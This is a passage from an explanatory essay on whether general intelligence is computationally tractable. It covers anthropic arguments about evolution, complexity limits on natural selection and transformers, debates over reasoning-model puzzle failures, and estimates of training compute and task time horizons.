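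Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of some reference class, such as everyone in the experiment. Heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. A number from 1 to 10 is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more people like you exist, so tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a number from 1 to 10 then favours heads by the same factor, which brings you back to even odds.

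If we apply self-sampling to the class of evolved civilisations, we can't infer from our own evolution whether intelligence evolves easily. If we add self-indication, and easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely beforehand, easy evolution becomes 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, because it produces that many more civilisations like ours. Shulman and Bostrom write that even if biologists had evidence favouring extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone using self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution wasn't that hard. But self-indication doesn't favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because if intelligence evolved very quickly, most civilisations would appear much earlier in their planet's life than ours did.

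Self-indication is hard to trust because it can override almost any biological evidence. It also implies that anyone who gives some chance to there being infinitely many observers like us should be certain that there are. If we reject it, we still have to look at how evolution actually went to tell whether Kosoy is right.

### Other intelligent animals

Under self-sampling, we can still learn from features of evolution that our existence didn't require. Suppose we consider it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets like ours. Humans would have existed without echolocation, so the fact that it evolved on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

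Intelligence outside the human line is evidence of the same kind. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and they can use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and those of elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty that, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

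So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal. In his slides, Shulman lists three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may also evolve fairly easily, the hard step may lie between clever animals and humans, or the common ancestor may by luck have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes are a precedent for the last explanation. They evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some control genes that their common ancestor already had.

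Only one living species has human-level intelligence, but that doesn't necessarily mean the last step to it was hard. The first species to reach that level may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions, and no other human species survives.

### The timing of evolution's steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our appearance on Earth suggests intelligence is rare. Nobody can calculate how long evolution typically needs to produce a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If evolution typically needed much less time than that, we would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter inferred that it typically needs much more, so few Earth-like planets ever produce a civilisation.

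The timing also limits the number of lucky steps. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who finish. In the successful attempts, the locks that normally take one, ten and a hundred hours all take about the same time, because every lock had to open within the hour. A lock that normally takes a million years would take about the same time too.

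Suppose evolution needs n hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing them within time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that complete all the steps within their habitable period T, the share that do so by time t is therefore (t/T)^n, however hard the individual steps are. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would have civilisations this early. With seven steps, 21% would, and with 50 steps, one in 70,000 would.

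This makes it very unlikely that evolution got lucky at hundreds of separate points. But it could still have gotten lucky at a single step with a chance of 1 in 10^1000, because the formula doesn't include the difficulty of the steps.

Since hard steps should usually lie hundreds of millions of years apart, Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Kosoy's argument needs only one hard step, but a recent date is a problem for it. If the hard module could appear only in an animal with a chimp-like brain, the wait should have been about as long as the 600 million years that she thinks trees will survive on Earth, rather than a few million. She suggests that the module needed only older features. The most recent might be hands, which she dates to about 100 million years ago.

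It also matters to engineers which steps in evolution were hard, because they don't have to repeat some of them, such as the origin of life. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* compares the appearance of cells with nuclei to a search algorithm that slows down as its problem grows, then speeds up when it switches to another type of solution. If evolution was stuck for a long time before these cells appeared, the obstacle had nothing to do with brains.

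Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the claim that intelligence evolves easily has strong support under the self-indication assumption and perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. That seems fair, although the self-sampling evidence is weakest for the step from clever animals to people, which may be the step that matters most to engineers.

### Guerzhoy's dilemma

Guerzhoy uses the possibility of extreme luck to challenge sceptics who say that human-level language is intractable. Such a sceptic might accept that people are physical systems produced by physical processes, but claim that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P differs from NP. Since Earth did produce such organisms, Guerzhoy concludes that, if the sceptic is right, either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened, perhaps one that observers were bound to see. He finds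 it easier to believe that P equals NP, since a minority of theorists already doubt that P differs from NP. A sceptic who takes P ≠ NP for granted may therefore be begging the question.

However, a single success at a fixed size can't contradict a claim about how the required computation grows with size. The cognitive scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Suppose each counts as one trial in a search for a language user, and the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the size n of the design. If the search takes 2^n trials, 10^40 are enough for n up to 132. If it takes 1.01^n, they are enough for n up to about 9,250. So even if the general problem is intractable and P differs from NP, evolution could have succeeded without unusual luck because the case it had to solve was small enough. It could also have been an easy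 case, just as natural proteins may be easy cases of protein folding.

The dilemma therefore works only against sceptics who think that finding a human-sized mind already takes an infeasible amount of computation. Many sceptics need this stronger claim, since a limit that applied only to much larger minds wouldn't stop engineers from building a human-level one.

P = NP would also not be enough to explain evolution's success, because it would mean that a fast algorithm exists for every problem in NP, not that mutation and selection amount to one. A physicalist who thinks evolution succeeded without extreme luck can more simply deny that producing language users was intractable. The dilemma gives sceptics good reason to reconsider their claim of intractability, but little reason to doubt that P differs from NP.

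Evolution shows that a physical process can find a human-like mind. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that learning a human-like program from records of human behaviour is intractable. Natural selection had no such records and depended instead on which organisms survived, so its success doesn't contradict this claim.

### What natural selection can find efficiently

In the 2009 paper *Evolvability*, Leslie Valiant adapted his definition of efficient learning to evolution. In his model, an organism follows a rule for responding to its surroundings, such as a rule for which proteins to make under which conditions. Its fitness depends on how closely this rule matches an ideal one. In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and variants that do better over a limited number of experiences replace the original. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the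 ideal rule within a polynomial number of generations, whichever rule in the class is ideal.

Natural selection can find rules like "respond when A, B and C are all present" if each condition is present half the time, independently of the others, because changes towards the ideal rule raise fitness by a detectable amount. Neither natural selection nor gradient descent can find parity rules efficiently, because a nearly correct parity rule does no better than chance. An engineer can easily find parity rules from noiseless data using Gaussian elimination, even though they are practically impossible for natural selection to find.

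Biologists often picture a population climbing a landscape in which height represents fitness. In 2019, Artem Kaznatcheev asked whether evolution can reach even a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation would improve. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes his finding that interactions between genes can make it hard to find a path to a peak. On the hardest landscapes, no evolutionary process reaches any peak in feasible time.

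Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons (2019) show in *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* that the number of improving mutations a population can make before it reaches a fitness peak depends heavily on how genes interact. Suppose each of n genes has two versions, and we draw a line between any two genes that affect fitness jointly. If the lines form a tree, the population can make at most n + n(n − 1)/2 improving mutations, which is 500,500 for 1,000 genes. If the network is slightly more complicated, with a treewidth of two and no gene connected to more than three others, the population can make more than 2^100 improving mutations on some landscapes of 401 genes.

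A population on such a landscape might still find a shorter way up, but Kaznatcheev proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) that on some landscapes every improving path from certain starting points is exponentially long. He also found single-peaked landscapes where a short path leads to the peak from every starting point, yet natural selection takes a number of steps exponential in roughly the cube root of n to reach it.

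None of this implies that intelligence is hard to evolve. Human brains needn't be at a fitness peak, and a population that never reaches one can keep improving indefinitely, which Kaznatcheev calls open-ended evolution.

A more relevant question is how long evolution takes to find a particular new ability. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) calculates how long a population needs to find genetic sequences with a new function. On many fitness landscapes, the time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours progress across a broad region. Polynomial time is enough if a process such as gene duplication keeps supplying new copies of a sequence that is only a few changes away from the target, because most copies can mutate away from the target and one will still reach it.

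Rich and colleagues apply complexity theory to the evolution of minds. They model evolution as a search for a cognitive architecture, from some permitted class, whose choices score well enough across a set of situations. Each possible action has a score in each situation. They prove that this search is NP-hard for all three of the proposals they criticise: the adaptive toolbox, massive modularity and resource-rational minds. The proofs are reductions from exact cover, the problem of putting everyone in exactly one team of three, using only teams from a given list. Neither random mutation nor cultural evolution avoids the difficulty, since theorists don't expect randomisation to make NP-hard problems tractable.

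By contrast, a mind that always finds the best action by checking every combination would be easy to evolve, because the program for such a search is short and stays the same length however complicated the world is. But the program is this simple only because it leaves all the work until the mind has to decide what to do, and each decision would then take exponentially long, too long to be practical.

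Like the earlier result on toolboxes, the proof covers every possible set of situations, while evolution had to deal only with those on Earth. Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly", meaning that it tends to present solvable tasks. Their best guess is that evolution left minds to configure their own strategies flexibly. A genome that specifies how to learn could be much easier to find than one that specifies what to do in every situation.

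## What language models can compute in principle

Even if general intelligence is tractable, a particular kind of machine may not be capable of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what a transformer can compute, and this depends mostly on whether it writes intermediate text before answering.

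### Answering at once

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token's list by combining it with information from other tokens, a step called attention, and then processing the result. The layer updates all the lists in parallel, so a longer input requires more computation but not more sequential steps. A model with 100 layers runs 100 layers in sequence whether the input has ten tokens or a hundred thousand.

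Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a small class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if it can be solved by circuits of polynomial size whose depth (the longest chain of gates from input to output) stays fixed as the input grows. The circuits may use "and", "or", "not" and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0.

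The proof constructs a circuit that computes the same function as the transformer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how to replace each layer with a small circuit. Attention averages numbers from many positions, which requires majority gates. The number of layers doesn't change with the input's length, so stacking the small circuits gives a circuit of constant depth. The theorem assumes that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 18 bits for a text of 256,000 tokens. More precision wouldn't help much, since *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

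Theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some tractable problems are too sequential for a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps. One is Horn-clause satisfiability, which amounts to deciding whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". Each inference may depend on the one before.

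Merrill and Sabharwal stress that these limits concern exact answers and sufficiently long inputs. Suppose a model must track five cups through a series of shuffles, a task that theorists believe is outside TC0. The obvious method takes one step per shuffle. A faster one combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, covering about a million shuffles in 20 rounds. If each round takes one layer, a 20-layer model could in principle track that many, although no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for long chains of rules.

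Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026, in a post cited by *Think Fast* (2026), that recent models can link two or three facts without writing out intermediate steps. For example, naming the capital of the country where a physicist was born requires linking two facts.

Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. This matters because parallelism makes it feasible to train very large models. They also mention, without claiming evidence, that these limits might help learning by reducing the number of rules a model can represent.

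### What written steps add

The 2022 theorem doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as language models do when they write a chain of thought. Each new token joins the input, and the model runs through all its layers again. A model that writes 1,000 tokens before answering therefore runs through its layers about 1,000 times in sequence. In the cup example, the model can write down the new order after every shuffle, which makes each step easy.

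Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. They can't solve more, because a polynomial number of passes takes only polynomial time. To show that they can solve all of P, Merrill and Sabharwal explain how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. The transformer can't erase what it has written, so it keeps a log of the symbol the machine wrote at each step, the direction it moved and its new internal state. To find the symbol on the current square, the transformer does the following:

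1. Add up all the moves so far to work out which square the machine is on.
2. Find the most recent time the machine was on that square.
3. Read the symbol the machine wrote then.

Attention can do all this in a fixed number of layers, so the transformer needs to write only one token for each step of the machine.

This construction assumes an idealised form of attention, which divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the others. It also assumes that each position attends only to earlier positions, not to itself, and it slightly changes how the network rescales its numbers. Real transformers use softmax attention, which gives every permitted position at least a little weight. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also imitate any Turing machine if their chain of thought has no length limit, so the extra power doesn't come only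 from the idealised attention.

Written steps are slow because each has to wait for the previous one. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies two alternatives that keep more of the parallelism. One is to add blank tokens to the input, which provide more working space but no more sequential steps. The other is looping, which runs a block of layers repeatedly. If the number of loops is polylogarithmic in the input's length, meaning that it grows as a power of the logarithm, the combination can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve in polylogarithmic time. Cup tracking is in NC, but following chains of rules is not, unless NC equals P.

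Precision matters for looped models too. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that looped models whose precision stays constant as inputs grow can compute only what circuits of the same depth and without majority gates can compute. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a result showing that looped models can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using the same number of iterations.

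| What the transformer can use | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Only the input | Only problems in TC0 |
| The input and polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly the problems in TC0 |
| Blank tokens and a number of loops that grows as a power of the logarithm | Exactly the problems in NC |
| A logarithmic number of written steps | Still only problems in TC0 |
| A number of written steps proportional to the input's length | Anything a machine with a fixed memory can do in one reading, such as tracking cups, and possibly more |
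| Polynomially many written steps | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited written steps | Anything a computer can compute |

Real models have a context window, a maximum length of text they can process at once, so strictly speaking each is a finite machine. External memory removes this restriction, because a model can store notes in files and fetch them when needed. A tool that runs code lets the model hand much of the sequential work to an ordinary computer, provided it writes a correct program. With both, the model has at least the power of an ordinary computer, and is limited by time, cost and mistakes.

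### Whether bounded work per token is a limit

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that language models can't correctly carry out tasks above a certain complexity. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they estimate that a model performs on the order of N² × d operations. A Llama model with three billion parameters used 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whatever the prompt asked. They conclude that if a task needs more operations than the model performs, the model will unavoidably "hallucinate", and so will any agent that uses it. They rely on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given substantially more time.

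This argument is sound for a single token. If a yes-or-no question provably takes more operations than one pass provides, a model that answers immediately can't reliably get it right. But a model's total work grows with the amount it writes. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is to list every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, and the model makes a new pass for every token in the list. Both the model and a person writing in a notebook would run out of space long before k = 30, which gives about a billion strings.

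Sikka and Sikka's matrix example fails for a different reason. Multiplying two 100 × 100 matrices in the usual way takes a million multiplications. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which together have 20,000 numbers, so N² is at least 400 million. By their own count, the model has more than enough operations.

Sikka and Sikka also claim that one agent can't check another's work on such tasks, because checking would take at least as long as the task itself. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. To check a claimed product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, we can multiply the second matrix by a random list of zeros and ones, multiply the first matrix by the result, and compare that with the claimed product multiplied by the same list. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty repetitions would miss an error at most about once in a million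 times. They take 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the standard method takes a billion.

Some answers are harder to check, such as the claim that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest possible. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 routes to compare, but that many comparisons are needed only if the check uses brute force. A textbook method that stores the best way to visit each subset of the cities needs roughly 4 × 10^8 steps.

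Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. One reason they give is that each step still has bounded complexity. But a computer processor also does a small, fixed amount of work per instruction, and it solves larger problems by executing more instructions. Their other reason is that the token budget is far too small for many complex tasks. This is a real practical constraint, but it depends on the budget and the task, and they accept that several models working together can achieve more than one model can.

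### The Illusion of Thinking

As evidence that reasoning models hit a limit, Sikka and Sikka cite experiments at Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could gradually make larger:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the model moves a stack of disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping, in which it swaps two rows of checkers by sliding and jumping.
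- River Crossing, in which it ferries actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.
- Blocks World, in which it rearranges stacks of blocks.

They tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

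Accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle as the puzzles grew. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks but almost always failed with eight or more. In River Crossing, it failed with only three actors and their agents, although the solution takes 11 moves. The models at first wrote more before answering larger puzzles, but they began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Giving them the solution algorithm made almost no difference. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that in the larger Hanoi puzzles, the models got the opening moves right, then broke rules or repeated positions.

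The sharp collapse in models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi doesn't necessarily mean that they reached a limit on reasoning. A puzzle with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks take 31, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, however many disks there are, and never recovers from a mistake. It will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and only 0.003% with ten.

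*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. It reproduced the collapse with randomly labelled disks, to rule out memorised solutions, and found that accumulating small random errors fitted the results. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks yet failed within 50 moves with twelve, as Shojaee and colleagues found. They also suggest that River Crossing was harder than its length implies because large examples are rare on the web.

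Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the solution for 12 disks but not for 13, and 15 disks would take about 328,000. The River Crossing tests with six or more pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people, and the models got no credit for recognising this. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

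The objection about unsolvable puzzles is clearly right, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, where a solution exists. The output limit doesn't explain the collapse at eight disks either, since 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that models sometimes stop early to keep their answers short. The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm, though Lawsen calls the test preliminary because it included few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had asked the models to carry out the algorithm, which is a different skill. People would also make mistakes in hundreds of moves.

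Tests in 2026 have found similar problems. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi still collapsed sharply once the solution was too long for the model to keep track of where the disks were. Stronger models released since then may get further before failing.

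Splitting a task into small steps could improve results more than using a stronger model. *LEAD* (2026) compares writing a whole solution in one context with giving the model only the current position and asking for the next move. With the second method, a program can ask for each move several times and take the majority answer. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong and its mistakes are independent, seven attempts per move would raise its chance of solving the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi from almost zero to about 99%. Real mistakes are partly systematic, so the gain would probably be smaller. Even so, a model's failure in one long answer is weak evidence about what a system built from that model can do.

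### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Even with tools and unlimited time, a language model can't do what no computer can do. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, derive a limit of this kind from three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may decline to answer.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
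- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three properties. One version of the proof adapts Alan Turing's argument about the halting problem. Suppose A is a deterministic AI system, and someone writes a program D that works as follows:

1. Ask A whether D will stop within a trillion steps.
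2. If A answers "no", stop.
3. Otherwise, run forever.

If A quickly answers "no", D stops, so A is wrong. If A answers "yes", D runs forever, so A is wrong too. To be accurate, A must either decline to answer or spend almost the full trillion steps before saying "no". In both cases, D doesn't stop within a trillion steps. People who assume A is accurate can work this out in a few lines, but A can't give the answer in any reasonable time.

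Panigrahy and Sharan extend the argument to planning and to finding a path through a graph, since the states of a running program can be treated as positions in a plan or points in a graph. They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If the probabilities must be within 0.25 of the true ones, the system must still decline to answer about some program that stops at least 99% of the time.

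The argument depends heavily on the definition of trust, which lets the human proof assume that A is accurate even if the only evidence is that A has passed many tests. Without that assumption, people couldn't rule out that A will wrongly answer "no" and make D stop. A can follow the same reasoning and conclude that D won't stop in time if A is accurate, but if A then answers "no", D stops and the answer is wrong.

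People can face the same problem. If you ask someone, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", they can't truthfully answer yes or no, but a bystander can correctly predict that they will stay silent. If a program could predict an accurate and trusted person's answers, that person would fail Panigrahy and Sharan's test too. The test requires a system to match what everyone else can prove about it, which is more than we normally mean by human-level reasoning.

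Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their examples are worst cases and that a system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Unlike Penrose, they don't claim that people can outdo every machine. They add that training a new system to handle D wouldn't remove the limit, because someone could write another program that calls the new system. Their theorem is a good reason not to expect an infallible system that answers every question people can answer, but a system that is occasionally wrong, as people are, may still reason at human level.

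### Having the power and learning to use it

The chain-of-thought theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. A transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle carry out the Tower of Hanoi algorithm without error, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested made mistakes even when they were given the algorithm. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider it a central challenge for the field to relate the theorems to how trained models behave.

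Guerzhoy thinks the "stochastic parrots" comparison is arguably accurate early in training and becomes less accurate with more training time and data. We therefore can't tell from an architecture's limits how close a particular model comes to them.

A fixed amount of sequential work per answer isn't a good reason to deny that a machine is intelligent. Neurons take a few milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face in half a second does it in perhaps a hundred sequential steps. People also use pen and paper for long calculations. The practical question is how many steps a task needs. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that researchers have calculated the minimum length of a chain of thought for various algorithmic problems, under an idealised form of attention. Nobody can yet calculate that minimum for running a business or making a scientific discovery, because nobody has stated those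 tasks precisely enough.

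## Whether measured progress points to a threshold

Researchers can't calculate how much computation it takes to learn to run a business, but they can estimate how much companies use to train their models and test what those models can do. If general intelligence becomes feasible above some amount of computation, these measurements might show what that amount is, or at least rule out some guesses.

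### Estimates from brains and evolution

Cotra (2020) made the best-known guesses at how much computation it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a model that could raise the world's rate of economic growth about tenfold. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written while she worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts its estimates from biological quantities, which she calls anchors.

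The smallest anchor is the computation a brain performs as a person grows up. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated that matching a brain takes roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to roughly 10^24 operations.

The largest anchor covers every nervous system in our ancestry since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny animal, like a nematode worm, performing 10^4 operations a second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they performed 10^25 operations a second. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which is about 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 operations.

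Cotra put more weight on estimates between these two, which assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain. These estimates depend on the "horizon", the length of time a model has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. A model that answers customers' calls gets useful feedback within minutes. One that must learn how to pick up a new trade might need a year (3 × 10^7 seconds) per trial. If it performs 10^16 operations a second and needs 3 × 10^14 trials (about one per parameter), training takes around 10^38 operations.

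The table compares her estimates with the largest known training run as of July 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. That run produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 and took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Later models may well have used more.

| Hypothesis | What training has to match | Cotra's median, in operations | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, with a large allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 20 |
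| Short horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20,000 |
| Genome | A model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million |
| Medium horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback after hours | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million |
| Long horizon | A brain-scale network with feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 200 billion |
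| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our ancestry | 10^41 | 200 trillion |

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continued at that rate from Grok 4, training runs would reach the lifetime estimate around 2027, the short-horizon estimate around 2031, the long-horizon estimate around 2041 and the evolution estimate around 2046. Better algorithms would bring these dates forward, and slower growth would push them back. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which can't keep lengthening indefinitely, so growth may slow. Without that third, computation would grow roughly threefold a year, and training runs would reach the long-horizon estimate around 2049 instead of 2041.

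Training runs passed the unadjusted anchor of 10^24, the computation of a human lifetime, several years ago, and Grok 4's training used 500 times that amount. Reaching the anchor was evidently not enough to produce a transformative model. Cotra had expected this, partly because GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had already been trained on the equivalent of 100 human lifetimes of text, and partly because babies may be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She therefore multiplied the anchor by about 1,000, then shifted the median up to 10^28 because companies would probably have found a transformative model already if it required much less computation. The adjusted hypothesis hasn't failed yet, but it will soon be hard to defend if nothing transformative appears.

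Grok 4's training took as much computation as less than a minute of evolution, if evolution performed 10^25 operations a second. Cotra made the same kind of comparison with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. If computers needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Computers had also learned to recognise objects with far less computation than evolution took to produce that ability. These examples suggest that the estimate based on evolution is much too high for at least some abilities.

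The evolution estimate may also be too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra counts only neurons and leaves out the complex environment the animals lived in. Simulating that environment could add many orders of magnitude. Cotra acknowledged a similar problem, that simulating the DNA of very simple ancestors might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. She gave about a 10% chance that the true requirement exceeds the evolution estimate, and thought 25% defensible. If evolution succeeded by luck, a search that can't rely on the same luck would need even more computation.

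All these figures concern training. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* considers the compute needed to run a human-level system, and argues that the brain's own computation is a good upper bound. If Carlsmith's figure for the brain is right, a single modern AI chip can perform about that much computation. Estimates of the compute needed to run such a system differ by many orders of magnitude, but even fairly high ones are small compared with the compute used in a training run.

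*10 quick takes about AGI* places a different threshold in the past. It argues that before about 2019, researchers used too little computation and data for many good ideas to work at all, and that since then they have been able to make steady progress by improving algorithms. This is plausible but hard to test, because computation kept growing too. It is also a threshold for useful research, so passing it doesn't show how far away general intelligence is.

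### How the cost grows with the length of a task

We can look at how much more computation somewhat harder tasks take, instead of guessing the total. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, provides the most useful data. It gives models tasks, mostly in software engineering and research. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimates rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

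If the computation required grew exponentially with task length, doubling with every extra hour, fivefold annual growth in available computation would lengthen the horizon by about 2.3 hours each year. If the requirement instead grew polynomially, as a fixed power of task length, the same growth in available computation would multiply the horizon by a constant factor each year.

METR's figures fit the second pattern much better. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes to 60, about 2.5 minutes a month. At that rate it would have reached 82 minutes by November 2025. METR measured 320 minutes, with a confidence interval that starts at 170.

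If the horizon L is proportional to C^a, where C is computation, we can also estimate a by dividing the logarithm of L's yearly growth factor by the logarithm of C's. Under METR's figures for models since 2023, L doubled every 131 days, or grew about sevenfold a year. With fivefold yearly growth in computation, a = ln 7 / ln 5, or about 1.2. But algorithms also improved. If they made each operation three times as useful every year, effective computation grew fifteenfold a year, and a falls to about 0.7.

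| Period | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth per year | a, counting computation only | a, with threefold better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.8 | 1.0 |

When a is 0.7, the effective computation needed for a task of length L grows as about L^1.4, so a task ten times as long takes about 25 times as much. This is slower than the quadratic growth Naam assumed for designing minds.

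However, this is weak evidence that general intelligence is tractable, mainly because task length is not input size. Suppose people need 2^n minutes to solve a problem with n interacting parts. Even a machine whose running time grew only in proportion to theirs would need time exponential in n. METR's trend compares machines with people, so it suggests that long tasks aren't disproportionately hard for machines, at least among the kinds METR tests, but it can't show growth in difficulty that people and machines share. A task may also be long because it contains many easy steps.

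The calculation also leaves out the computation that models use while working on a task. Companies have increased this a great deal, since newer models write long chains of thought and may run for hours. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Computation per task may have grown faster or slower than that, but a proper estimate of *a* would have to include it.

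*METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth since 2024 will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable fraction of spending on computation. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% while the total budget grows fivefold, spending on reinforcement learning grows 250-fold. After that, the share can at most double, so spending on reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

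METR's measurements are also uncertain. METR chose its tasks without rigid criteria, and when it changed the set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while one for GPT-4 fell by 57%. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. So we don't know whether the latest models are on, above or below the trend.

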